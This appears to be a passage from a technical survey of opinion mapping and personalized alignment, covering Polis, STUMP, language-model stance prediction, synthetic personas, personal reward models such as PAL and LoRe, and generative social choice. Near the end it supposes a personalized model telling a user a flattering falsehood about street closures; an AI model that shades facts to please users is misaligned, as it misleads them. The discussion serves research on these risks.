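Next, principal components analysis finds the direction along which people differ most. Each person's votes on closing streets and widening the ring road are opposite, so the first component combines those two columns, with weights of 0.71 and −0.71. It puts Ana and Ben at 1.41 and Cleo and Dev at −1.41, and accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the table. The second component is the vote on the market, which puts Ana and Cleo at 1 and Ben and Dev at −1.

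People who vote on few statements end up near the centre of the map because averages fill most of their row. To offset this, Polis multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Dev's factor is √(4/3), or about 1.15, which moves him from (−1.41, −1) to (−1.63, −1.15). Polis then clusters the points with K-means, a standard algorithm, trying two to five groups and keeping the number that gives the clearest separation. With two groups, Ana and Ben form one, and Cleo and Dev form the other.

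In 2015, Taiwan's vTaiwan project used Polis to consult the public on regulating Uber. The final map covered 1,238 people and 98 statements. Its first component separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22% of the variation. The second seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2%. The two-dimensional map therefore left out more than 70% of the variation in the votes.

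The votes nevertheless showed distinctions that a standard encoder might miss. Opponents of Uber tended to disagree that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. The two complaints are close in subject, but they are separate columns in the vote table, and those columns are similar only if the same people vote the same way on both.

### A statement without votes has no position

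If someone adds a fifth statement, "Turn the market square over to pedestrians", it has no votes and therefore no average. If its column is filled with any single number, subtracting the column's average leaves only zeros, so the statement has no weight on either component. The pavement statement also has no weight, because everyone who saw it agreed, which means a statement nobody has voted on looks the same on the map as a unanimous one.

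The first vote doesn't help. If Ana agrees, the average is +1, Polis fills in +1 for everybody else, and the column is constant again. The statement gets a position only when two votes on it differ. Polis also estimates the share of a group that agrees with a statement as

(1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes),

which is one half for both groups when nobody has voted. Anyone who can read the new statement would guess that Ana and Ben are more likely to support it than Cleo and Dev.

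Polis deals with the problem by showing new statements more often, so that they collect votes quickly. The chance that it shows a statement next depends on the square of a product of several factors. One factor is 1 + 2^(3 − N/5), where N is the number of votes the statement has so far. This factor is 9 for a new statement and 2 for one with 15 votes, so if the other factors are equal, Polis is about 20 times as likely to show the new one.

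The other factors favour statements that many people support and that spread people out on the map. This makes good use of participants' time but means the missing votes are not a random sample. Small and colleagues acknowledge that it also violates an assumption behind the √(C/Cₚ) correction, and they call their handling of missing data "somewhat ad hoc". *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that in large conversations with thousands of statements, most people vote on fewer than 100, so more than 90% of the table can be empty.

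Filling a gap with the average vote gives everyone the same prediction. A latent factor model gives each person their own. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe the one behind Community Notes, the system through which users of X rate one another's fact-checks. It predicts user u's rating of note n as

v = m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ fₙ.

Here m is a constant, iᵤ is the user's general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iₙ is the note's general appeal. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the user's and the note's positions on a learned scale, and their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The model has a free term for popularity, iₙ, which Blair and colleagues' projection lacks.

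However, if a note has no ratings, the data can't determine iₙ or fₙ, so new notes are as much of a problem here as on Polis. Revel and Pénigaud also report an observation by Max Nickel and Smitha Milli that the fitting procedure seems to produce polarised positions even when the votes are not polarised. A clear gap between two camps on such a scale is therefore weak evidence that the camps exist.

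### STUMP: adding text to the vote table

Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, addressed the problem of new statements with STUMP, which combines a language model with a latent factor model. Remesh uses it to infer missing votes. The factor model uses votes to learn which people tend to agree, and text embeddings indicate which statements are similar. When the statement about the market square arrives, its embedding should be close to that of "Close more streets to cars", so votes on the older statement can help predict votes on the new one. In the same way, votes from one discussion or language can help predict votes in another.

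Using the text also reintroduces the weakness of standard embeddings. Until people vote on "Open more streets to cars", a model that relies on semantic similarity may wrongly predict that Ana and Ben will support it. Later votes can correct this mistake, an advantage over cosine similarity alone.

Konya and colleagues measure success by data efficiency,

NK / n,

where N is the number of people, K is the number of statements and n is the number of votes that people actually cast. Suppose 1,000 people each write one statement and vote on 20. The full table has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 cells and people have filled 20,000 of them, so the ratio is 50. With 2,000 people who do the same, there are 4,000,000 cells and 40,000 votes, and the ratio is 100. Doubling the votes has doubled the ratio.

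Konya and colleagues report that data efficiency grows in proportion to n for two ways of choosing which votes to request. This is because the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of people and statements grow. That is a major advantage for a large consultation, which can add people without asking each person to vote more often.

The ratio means little without a standard of accuracy, because a program that put "agree" in every empty cell could reach any ratio. Revel and Pénigaud give STUMP's reported accuracy as 75 to 80%. How good that is depends on how lopsided the votes are. If 70% of votes on a typical statement are with the majority, guessing the majority every time is right 70% of the time, and STUMP removes between a sixth and a third of the errors that guessing would make. If the votes split evenly, it removes at least half.

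*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes how Remesh uses these inferences. Participants write one answer to a moderator's question, then vote on other people's answers. Half the time they agree or disagree with an answer, and half the time they choose between two. Remesh picks the answers uniformly at random, which avoids the uneven sampling that complicates Polis's data. Within a few minutes the model fills in the rest of the table, and the moderator sees the percentage of participants who agree with each answer. By 2023 the United Nations had used Remesh more than 50 times, including in Libya during the negotiations that led to a ceasefire.

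These percentages combine real and inferred votes, and the inferred votes can far outnumber the real ones. In the example with 1,000 people, each statement receives about 20 real votes, and the model infers the other 980. On their own, 20 votes give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so a result of 60% support would be compatible with a clear majority against. The model's random mistakes about individuals will largely cancel out in the total, but a mistake about a whole group will skew it.

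Remesh has since added a check by participants. In a version it described in November 2024, a language model condenses the most representative answers into new statements, experts review them, and participants vote on them. Researchers who use Remesh's data also have to account for the inferred votes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) repeated its analysis on small-group discussions in which everyone had voted on everything, so that its findings would not depend on Remesh's inferences.

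### Asking a language model for a person's stance

A language model can also predict a vote without a table of votes. The prompt lists what a person has said or how they have voted, and the model predicts whether they would agree with a new statement. Small and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a model not trained for the task. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, so people agreed about 90% of the time when it predicted a 90% chance of agreement. Most of its predictions had at least 90% confidence.

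Together these two results imply an accuracy above 70%, since more than half of the predictions were right at least 90% of the time and the rest should be at least as accurate as a coin flip. But a model can be well calibrated without distinguishing between individuals. If 90% of participants support better pavements, a model that gives everyone a 90% chance of agreeing is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't identify who disagrees.

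Malone and colleagues used data from Debate.org to test how much a model's predictions improve when it has information about the person. For each of the 5,775 users with at least five recorded beliefs, they used the oldest 80% of beliefs as context and the newest 20% as the test, for a total of 26,852 test beliefs. To keep the context from revealing the answer, they removed any earlier belief whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the test belief. Nine open-weight models predicted each stance with no information about the user, with a demographic profile, with earlier beliefs, or with both. The table gives macro F1 scores, where guessing would score about 50.

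| Information in the prompt | Average of nine models | Best model (Phi-4) | Average on religion | Average on politics | Average on sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 46.4 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 60.0 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 48.4 |
| Earlier beliefs | 56.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 52.3 |
| Both | 57.8 | 63.5 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 51.8 |

The first row is a control in which the model had no information about the user and could rely only on general knowledge of what people think. That knowledge barely helped, so the gains in the other rows must come mostly from information about the person, not from the popularity of the propositions.

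Demographics and earlier beliefs appear about equally useful on average, but the demographic profiles include users' own descriptions of their politics and religion, as well as details such as age, income and education. A profile that lists "Agnostic" already gives the model a belief about God, which helps explain why the profile alone does well on religion. On sports, where the profile contains no relevant opinion, earlier beliefs help about three times as much as demographics.

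More context did not always help. Most models scored lower when users had more than 50 earlier beliefs. Malone and colleagues suggest this is because the models struggle with long inputs. Very active users may also be harder to predict, although Lee and colleagues' belief space became more accurate as users' voting records grew.

Phi-4 scored 62.0 when given only earlier beliefs, slightly above the 59.0 of that belief space, which was trained on more than a million triplets from the same site. The two tests used different users and different splits of the data, so the three-point gap is uncertain. Still, a general-purpose model that never trained on the task was at least competitive with an encoder built for it. The study's nine models have only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones were already in wide use when it appeared in November 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to how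 well prompting can work.

Developers have begun to build on such predictions. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) gives a model a transcript of what a participant has said and asks how much that person would agree with a policy recommendation, from 0 to 100. A transcript is much richer than a list of votes because it can record experiences and reasons as well as opinions. But it also leaves the model more freedom to fill gaps with assumptions about what kind of person is speaking.

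### Synthetic respondents are too consistent

Survey research suggests that those assumptions can be systematically wrong. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) asked 28 language models to play people with given demographic traits and answer 52 attitude questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They then compared the correlations between the models' answers with those between real people's answers in 2024.

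Barrie and Cerina compare synthetic respondents with real people on what political scientists call constraint, the degree to which a person's opinion on one question limits their likely opinions on others. One measure is the share of variation in the answers that the first principal component explains. The other is based on the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 if the answers are unrelated and falls towards 0 as they become predictable from one another. On both measures, the synthetic respondents were substantially more constrained than real people.

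Suppose, for example, that opinion divides evenly on each of two yes-or-no questions, and that the correlation between the answers is 0.4 among real people and 0.8 among synthetic ones. The first component then explains (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70% of the variation among real people and 90% among synthetic ones. The share who answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 30% among real people but only 10% among synthetic ones. Comparing the totals for each question would not reveal this difference, because they are the same in both populations.

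Barrie and Cerina also found that the models' answers depended more on demographics than real respondents' answers did. Accounting for the persona's traits reduced the constraint far more among synthetic respondents than among real ones. When they projected both sets of answers onto dimensions derived from the real survey, the models' answers exaggerated the main dimension and missed much of the secondary structure. Such a simulation would tend to leave out people like the churchgoer who believes in God and supports abortion rights.

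An example from Malone and colleagues shows how this might happen in a single prediction. The profile describes a user as agnostic, and his earlier beliefs include that people should rely more on logic than on faith. The model predicts that he does not think the creation of the universe requires a God, and its written reasoning cites his "established atheism". The prediction is reasonable, but it treats an agnostic as an atheist. On a question that divides agnostics from atheists, the same step would make the prediction wrong.

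Barrie and Cerina tested prompts that contain only demographics, so their evidence counts most against those prompts. A person's own votes can contradict the stereotype, and a model that gives them enough weight should preserve more of people's mixed views. But Small and colleagues warned in 2023 that even when the prompt includes a voting record, predictions could systematically misrepresent groups whose views don't follow the usual ideological pattern. They reject replacing participants with simulations, for both ethical and accuracy reasons.

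Language models can recover realistic belief structures when they have real people's words. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Belief Inference*, Papakonstantinou, Zhiteneva and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to identify beliefs in social media posts and mapped how those beliefs go together. They checked the results against human annotations and survey responses, and concluded that the model recovers the structure effectively. The combinations of beliefs in their study came from the people who wrote the posts, whereas the models in Barrie and Cerina's study had to produce the combinations themselves.

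### How the methods compare with a trained space

The table sets these methods beside Blair and colleagues' tuned encoder and their projection.

| Method | Votes needed on the topic | New statement | New person | Main cost | What one can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Votes from dozens of people on tens of statements | No position until votes on it differ | Needs seven votes | Participants' time | How each vote affects the map |
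| STUMP | A constant number per person | Predicted from its text and other votes | Needs some votes | Participants' time, plus fitting the model | Which votes are real and which inferred |
| Prompted language model | None | Predicted from its text | Needs votes, a profile or a transcript | One prediction for each person and statement | The model's written reasons |
| Tuned encoder | None | Placed from its text | Needs a written opinion | Embedding each text once | Distances between texts |
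| Projection | About 50 triplets | Placed from its text | Needs a written opinion | Embedding each text once, plus fitting a small matrix | Distances in about 20 unlabelled dimensions |

Their published scores don't show which method is most accurate, because they aren't all measured the same way. STUMP predicted 75 to 80% of votes correctly, while the projection got 77.6% of triplets right. Always predicting "agree" can score well on single votes if most statements are popular, but it doesn't help on triplets, because each one pairs an accepted statement with a rejected one.

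The methods differ more clearly in how much computation they need. To fill in the whole table of votes for Bowling Green's 222 participants and 607 statements, a prompted model must make almost 135,000 predictions, though one prompt can cover several. An encoder has to process at most 829 texts, and comparing the embeddings afterwards takes almost no computation. Prompting is practical for checking a few proposals against a few hundred people, but a platform that must rank every new statement for every participant has good reason to use an embedding space instead.

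Polis is the easiest to audit. Anyone with the vote table can recompute the map and see which votes determine Dev's position on it, although someone still has to decide what each axis means. A language model's written reasons are easier to read, but they can misdescribe the person, as with the agnostic's "established atheism", and a plausible explanation may not be what produced the prediction. The tuned encoder gives no reasons, so its users can only check whether the distances between examples, such as a statement and its negation, make sense.

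Predictions can also help decide which votes to collect. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, train a language model to simulate a person's future answers, then ask the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) extends the idea to groups. In each round, its system chooses a question and which people to ask, then uses demographics and similarities between people to predict how the others would answer. In the street example, such a system could use Cleo's vote on the market square to predict Dev's, since the two have agreed on traffic so far. But Dev sees the square differently, and the system would miss that if it never asked him.

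## Reward models with an ideal point for each user

PAL (Chen et al., ICLR 2025) is a reward model that applies the same geometry to a language model's responses to a prompt. It scores each response by its distance from the user's ideal point. Learning each user's point from scratch would take more comparisons than most people will make, so PAL learns a few ideal points that the whole population shares, called prototypes, and describes each user as a mix of them.

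### Prototypes and weights

With K prototypes p₁, …, p_K, each user has weights w₁, …, w_K that are never negative and add up to 1. The user's ideal point is

a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K.

Let c be the prompt and x a response. In the first version of PAL, Model A, the user's utility is

U(x, c) = −‖f(x, c) − f(a)‖²,

where f is a small neural network that maps a language model's embeddings into a new space. Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so in their notation a lower "reward" is better.

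Model A gives a user the same ideal point for every prompt. But someone may want a short answer to a factual question and a long one to a request for advice. In Model B, each prototype is a function g that turns the prompt into a point, and the weights mix those points:

z(c) = w₁g₁(c) + … + w_K g_K(c), with U(x, c) = f(x) · z(c).

Model B is still an ideal-point model. It scales every f(x) to length 1, so the response with the largest product is also the nearest to z, as with cosine similarity.

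Training starts from random networks, prototypes and user weights. Each step draws a small batch of comparisons from all users' data, computes the ideal points of the users in the batch, and scores both responses in each comparison. It then adjusts the networks, the prototypes and those users' weights to make the chosen responses score higher than the rejected ones. Everyone's answers shape the networks and prototypes, but only a user's own answers directly change that user's weights.

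### Placing a new user

Suppose that f leaves positions unchanged and that the space has the two dimensions of the earlier street example, support for restricting cars and concern for people who need one. The first prototype, at (1, 0), wants streets closed without exemptions. The second, at (−1, 1), wants them open for the sake of people who depend on cars. A user with weights 0.7 and 0.3 is at

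0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−1, 1) = (0.4, 0.3).

A language model has written one response that recommends closures with exemptions, at (0.5, 1), and another that recommends no change, at (−0.5, 0.5). Their squared distances from the user are 0.50 and 0.85, so the user prefers the first response with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.35)), or 59%. The probability would be 78% for someone at the first prototype and 15% for someone at the second.

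To place a new user, PAL keeps the networks and prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. With two prototypes, it learns a single number w, the weight on the first. In the example, the difference in utility between the two responses is 3w − 1.75. If a new user sees ten pairs of responses at these positions and chooses exemptions six times, the best-fitting w solves 3w − 1.75 = log(6/4), which gives 0.72. Choosing exemptions five times would give 0.58, and seven times would give 0.87. Ten answers are therefore enough to place the user roughly, but changing one answer moves w by about 0.14.

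Chen and colleagues prove that, for Model A with a linear map and enough training users, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes rather than the much larger number of embedding dimensions. Their error bound for new users has one part that shrinks as more people contribute to training and another that shrinks as the new user answers more questions, so extra answers from a new user can't make up for a shared map learned from too few people.

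Mixing prototypes also limits where a user's ideal point can be. The resident in the first example has an ideal point at (1, 0.5), which is not on the line between these two prototypes. The resident's true ideal point gives an 85% chance of preferring exemptions, but no mix of the prototypes gives more than 78%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to people outside the region its prototypes span, and suggest that future versions keep learning new prototypes.

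### Results on summaries, personas and images

The main experiment on text uses Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In the version Chen and colleagues used, the labels depend on summary length. Most of the ten training users prefer longer summaries, and the rest prefer shorter ones. To test PAL on new users, the researchers randomly assigned 70% of 31 other annotators to prefer longer summaries and relabelled their comparisons to match. PAL had two prototypes and used ten comparisons to place each new user.

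| Model | Training users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, the same for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, with five clusters of users | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL Model A, language model tuned | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL Model B, language model frozen | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL Model B, language model tuned | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and P-DPO is a personalized version. P-DPO treats all new users alike and doesn't use their ten comparisons, which makes PAL's 37-point lead over it on new users less impressive. Always predicting that the user prefers the longer summary would be right about 70% of the time if the new users contributed equally, and only the tuned Model B does much better than that.

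A fairer comparison is PAL with a single prototype, which gets 60.0% on the training users with the tuned Model B, so the second prototype adds almost 33 points. This is good evidence that PAL can find two opposed groups without being told which users belong to each. But length is an easy difference to find, since a program that counted words could identify a user's group from one comparison.

Model A depends heavily on the embeddings it starts from. It gets 52.9% on training users with a frozen OPT-350M, the language model used for the table, and 73.0% with a frozen DistilBERT, which Chen and colleagues think gives better sentence embeddings.

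In the persona experiment, simulated users have one interest each, such as art or maths, and say whether they agree with statements that express various interests. PAL's accuracy for training users approaches 100% as the number of prototypes reaches the true number of personas, provided there are enough users and comparisons. New users need more comparisons as the number of prototypes grows, because PAL has to learn more weights for each user. Since each user has only one interest, the experiment doesn't test whether PAL can represent a mixture of interests.

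PAL also works on images. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated pictures, Model B gets 70.5% of test comparisons right, against 68.0% for PickScore, an earlier reward model with over 150 times as many trained parameters. But Chen and colleagues used only one prototype here, so the improvement doesn't come from modelling differences between users. To create users with different preferences, they added colour filters to the pictures and assigned one group to prefer warm tones and another to prefer cold ones. At the strongest setting, PAL got 95.2% right, against 75.4% for a single reward model.

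### Rubrics that remove disagreement

Chen and colleagues had to create these differences because the original data contain so few. Users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 Pick-a-Pic training pairs that more than one user had labelled, and on none of the 2,714 such pairs in the validation and test sets. On those 2,714 pairs, a model with many ideal points can't beat a good model with one.

They attribute the uniformity to how researchers collect the data. Annotators often receive a rubric, a set of criteria for choosing the better item, so their answers reflect how they apply the rubric instead of what they like. The team behind the original Reddit summaries also kept only annotators who agreed with the researchers often enough. In their first preprint, from 2024, Chen and colleagues write that rigid rubrics "wash away heterogeneity". So if a single reward model predicts such data well,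 that is weak evidence that people want the same things.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, estimate how much personalization could improve predictions of the real summary labels. For the five annotators with the most labels, the majority's choice matches each annotator's own 81% to 87% of the time. They think people are unlikely to be more than 90% consistent with themselves. If so, even a perfect personal model would be only about three to nine percentage points more accurate than the majority's choice.

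Simulated users avoid this problem, but they are perfectly consistent, which makes their preferences easier to learn than real people's. They are still common in tests. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates personal reward models on three benchmarks. Two of them construct users from dimensions of response quality, and the third constructs users by combining existing reward models.

### Low-rank weights and reward features

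Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, keep PAL's user weights but drop the ideal point. Their model gives each response B basis rewards, and a user's reward is the weighted sum

r(x, c) = w₁R₁(x, c) + … + w_B R_B(x, c).

The approach is "low-rank" because a few basis rewards generate every user's rewards. PAL's Model B is a special case, since its product f(x) · z(c) is also a sum with one term for each prototype. But LoRe's basis can be simpler, and in the experiments it is a linear map of a frozen reward model's 4,096-dimensional embedding.

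Bose and colleagues compared the methods on the original labels of 40 Reddit annotators and on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The Reddit figures below use 150 comparisons from each training user and 50 from each new one.

| Reward model | Reddit, training users | Reddit, new users | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
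| One for everyone | 63.2% | 64.3% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| PAL | 64.4% | 63.8% | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 66.2% | 66.7% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

On real Reddit preferences, PAL barely improves on a single reward model, as expected from the estimate by Dong and colleagues. On PRISM, it predicts the preferences of training users well but does worse than the single model on new users. These tests put PAL at a disadvantage because Bose and colleagues ran it on frozen embeddings and PRISM has fewer than four comparisons per person.

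LoRe's ten-point lead over the single model on new PRISM users is surprisingly large given so few answers. Giving all new users the same average weights would test whether personalization explains the lead. LoRe would then be a single linear reward model, like the one in the first row, so any remaining lead would have to come from the training procedure.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents almost the same model as LoRe but allows negative weights. A user who dislikes long responses can have a negative weight on length, whereas LoRe would need a separate basis reward for brevity. Fitting a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which standard methods solve reliably.

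To control how much people disagree, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who either like or dislike each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users. After ten comparisons from each new user, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. When the researchers instead fitted personal weights to the features of a reward model trained without user identities, the resulting model did no better than an impersonal one. The shared features therefore have to be learned from data that show who made each choice.

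They also show that collecting more comparisons from the same number of annotators cannot remove all the error in estimating how well a model serves the wider population. By their bound, a fixed budget is better used on many people making few comparisons each. The Reddit dataset is close to the opposite, with 40 annotators and about 4,000 comparisons from each. When everyone agrees, personal weights do not help and can increase the training data needed.

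A system can ask new users fewer questions if it chooses them carefully. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum and asks each user to compare the pair of responses whose predicted outcome is most uncertain, given the user's answers so far. It reports that 10 to 20 questions are enough. The resulting weights are still estimates, like the 0.72 in the street example. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that earlier methods are unreliable partly because they treat such weights as exact, and adds a measure of uncertainty to the weights.

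### Matching vote shares without identities

All these methods need to know which comparisons came from the same person. Many datasets record only the share of annotators who preferred each response. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use those shares to train a small set of reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. The predicted share of people who prefer response y to response y′ is the total weight of the functions that score y higher:

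p̂(y over y′) = sum of αⱼ over every j with rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(y′).

The set is pairwise calibrated if p̂ matches the true share for every pair. If 60 of 100 people prefer one response to another, functions with a total weight of 0.6 must score it higher. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed to keep the mean squared error below ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, however large the population.

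In practice, the reward models are trained one at a time, each on the error left by the previous ones. On four datasets, two to four models were often enough to beat the best possible single model that always predicts the majority's choice. On a 60–40 split, that model has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model could predict 60% and have no error. The result therefore doesn't show that several reward functions predict votes better than one. Their advantage comes later, when developers train a separate language model on each function instead of one model towards the majority.

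Vote shares, like the survey totals for synthetic respondents, don't show which opinions the same people hold, so a calibrated reward function may combine opinions that few people hold together. Halpern and colleagues accept this limitation and do not claim to recover the actual groups.

Anonymous comparisons also don't show how strong each person's preference is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favours medium ones, which nobody strongly wants. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. Pairing each comparison with a second one from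 the same person allows a partial correction.

### From a personal score to a response

The simplest way to use a personal score is to have a language model write several responses and show the user the one that scores highest. In the street example, suppose a third response, at (1, 0), recommends closing streets to all cars. Its squared distance from the user at (0.4, 0.3) is 0.45, slightly less than the 0.50 for closures with exemptions, so the user sees the stricter proposal. That proposal ranks last for a new user who chose exemptions five times out of ten, but first for one who chose them six times. Small errors in a user's weights can therefore change the advice they get.

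Barreto and colleagues tested this method on simulated users, with 40 candidate responses per prompt. Their personal model's choices beat those of an impersonal reward model more often as the number of candidates grew. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found less encouraging results with reward models each trained on one user's data. On a product-review task, these models did worse than one trained on everyone's data, and both kinds fell far short of what a perfect scorer could achieve with the same candidates. Pooling data across users, as PAL and LoRe do, is one way to avoid having too little data for each person.

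Ranking can't help if none of the candidates suits the user. The alternative is to train a language model against the score, but doing that separately for every user would take a lot of compute. If each user's reward is a weighted sum of basis rewards, developers can instead train one language model for each basis reward and combine the models in different proportions for different users. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid retraining by steering the language model as it writes. In their test with real people, the personalized responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. A comparison with responses tuned to a different user would show how much of that success depends on matching responses to the user.

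Such evidence is scarce because researchers who work with existing datasets cannot ask the original users about new responses. Bose and colleagues point out that these researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and that this model may be biased towards majority tastes.

### Telling users what they already think

A personal reward model supports steerable pluralism, where a model answers from a particular perspective. PAL infers that perspective from a user's choices, so the user may not know what it is or be able to correct it. Pairwise calibrated rewards are more flexible. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing answers from every language model in the set, choosing the one that fits the user, or picking one at random according to the weights.

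Choosing the best fit is risky because utility in Model A is highest when the response is exactly at the user's ideal point. Training a language model to maximise this utility therefore pushes it towards the user's own position. The score also doesn't separate tastes from beliefs. If a resident who dislikes street closures asks whether the last one reduced traffic, a response that says it didn't may score higher even if it did.

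Dong and colleagues found a related problem with personal reward models, some of which scored up to 20% lower on safety and reasoning benchmarks. Shirali and colleagues note that a single model for everyone may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward functions small partly to avoid echo chambers, though each model in a small set could still repeat one group's opinions back to that group.

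A more direct safeguard would be to personalize only part of the score. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add to the model hand-made features for safety and factual accuracy. If developers also gave those features the same fixed weight for everyone, a user's choices could change an answer's tone and emphasis with less effect on its facts. Someone would still have to decide which features get a fixed weight, and some questions, such as whether to close a street, mix facts with values.

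Researchers cannot use preference accuracy to tell whether such a safeguard works, because a model that always predicts which answer will please the user scores 100%. They would need to check the factual accuracy of personalized answers separately and measure whether people's views narrow after they have used the system for some time.

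## Choosing statements that represent a group

A consultation with hundreds of participants usually has to end in a handful of statements. The same problem arises when a language model summarises public opinion on an issue. If people and statements share a preference space, the task is to place a few points so that people are close to them. Mathematicians call this facility location, because choosing where to build a city's fire stations is a similar problem. Blair and colleagues also suggest using the space to form discussion groups, citing research that found groups discuss best when their members disagree moderately. Organisers now often balance groups by demographics, a rough proxy for views, but positions in the space would let them set the level of disagreement directly.

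### Total distance, worst distance and fair shares

Suppose six people are on a line, four at 0 and two at 9, and there is room for one statement.

| Position of the statement | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 9 |
| 4.5 | 27 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 |

The k-median criterion selects the k statements that minimise the sum of people's distances to their nearest statement. With k = 1, it selects 0, which matches the majority's view exactly but does not represent the other two people. The k-center criterion minimises the largest of these distances instead, and selects 4.5, a position that nobody holds.

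Platforms face the same choice when they look for statements that bridge two camps. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. Scoring each statement by its approval in the less favourable party ranks the second one higher, although about two-thirds of people don't approve of it.

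With three statements to choose, everyone in the example can be represented. Proportional fairness entitles any group of at least n/k people to one statement, where n is the number of people and k is the number of statements chosen. Here n/k is 6/3 = 2, so the two people at 9 are a large enough group. A slate (the set of chosen statements) is unfair if every member of such a group would be closer to some other statement than to the nearest one on the slate. Statements at 0, 1 and 2 are therefore an unfair slate, because both people at 9 would be closer to a statement at 9.

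The criteria can also disagree when there are several statements. Suppose four people are at 0, 0, 2 and 2 and the other two are alone at 100 and 200. With three statements, k-median and k-center both place one at each isolated person and leave one for the other four. Proportional fairness rules this out, because two people at the same position are a third of the group and can claim one of the three statements there. Statements at 0, 2 and 100 satisfy proportional fairness. They leave the person at 200 badly served, but one person is too small a share of the group to claim a statement.

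### Writing the slate with a language model

These criteria pick positions, but each position still needs a written statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) introduced a method that uses a language model to write these statements. The model answers discriminative queries by predicting how much a participant would like a given statement, and generative queries by writing a new statement that suits as many people in a given set as possible.

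In each round, the model writes a statement that makes the n/k-th most satisfied person as satisfied as possible. The n/k people who like it most then count as represented and leave the pool, and the next round serves those who remain. Fish and colleagues reduced the opinions of 100 participants to five statements, so each statement represented 20 people. For the six people on the line, three rounds would produce two statements at 0 and one at 9.

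The resulting slate satisfies balanced justified representation, which means the process can match each person to one statement, with the same number of people per statement, so that no group of n/k people has a shared grievance. A group has a shared grievance if, for some level θ, another statement would give every member a utility of at least θ, while the statements matched to them give each member less than θ.

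Suppose a group had such a grievance, and consider the first round in which one of its members left the pool. The whole group was still in the pool when that round began, so the other statement would have given n/k people at least θ. The model wrote the best possible statement for the n/k-th person, so everyone who left in that round got at least θ. That includes the group's member, which contradicts the grievance.

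The proof assumes perfect answers to both queries. In practice, according to Revel and Pénigaud, the model was not sensitive enough to the value of n/k, so Fish and colleagues also had it write candidate statements for clusters of similar opinions and for random draws of participants. Participants liked statements that a model wrote without the rounds about as much as those from the full process. The reason to use the full process is therefore its guarantee to groups, not higher ratings.

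*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) allows for imperfect queries and limits the slate's total length instead of the number of statements. With 100 people and a 200-word limit, each person's share is two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. The algorithm starts at the highest level of utility and adds any statement that enough people support at that level. It removes those supporters, then moves down a level when no remaining statement has enough support. The guarantee weakens gradually as the queries become less accurate, so a group must be larger, or its grievance greater, before the slate counts as unfair.

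The PROSE system uses GPT-4o for the queries. It beat four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality in four tests based on drug reviews and a Polis discussion. The people who wrote those texts never rated the new statements, so their satisfaction scores are also predictions.

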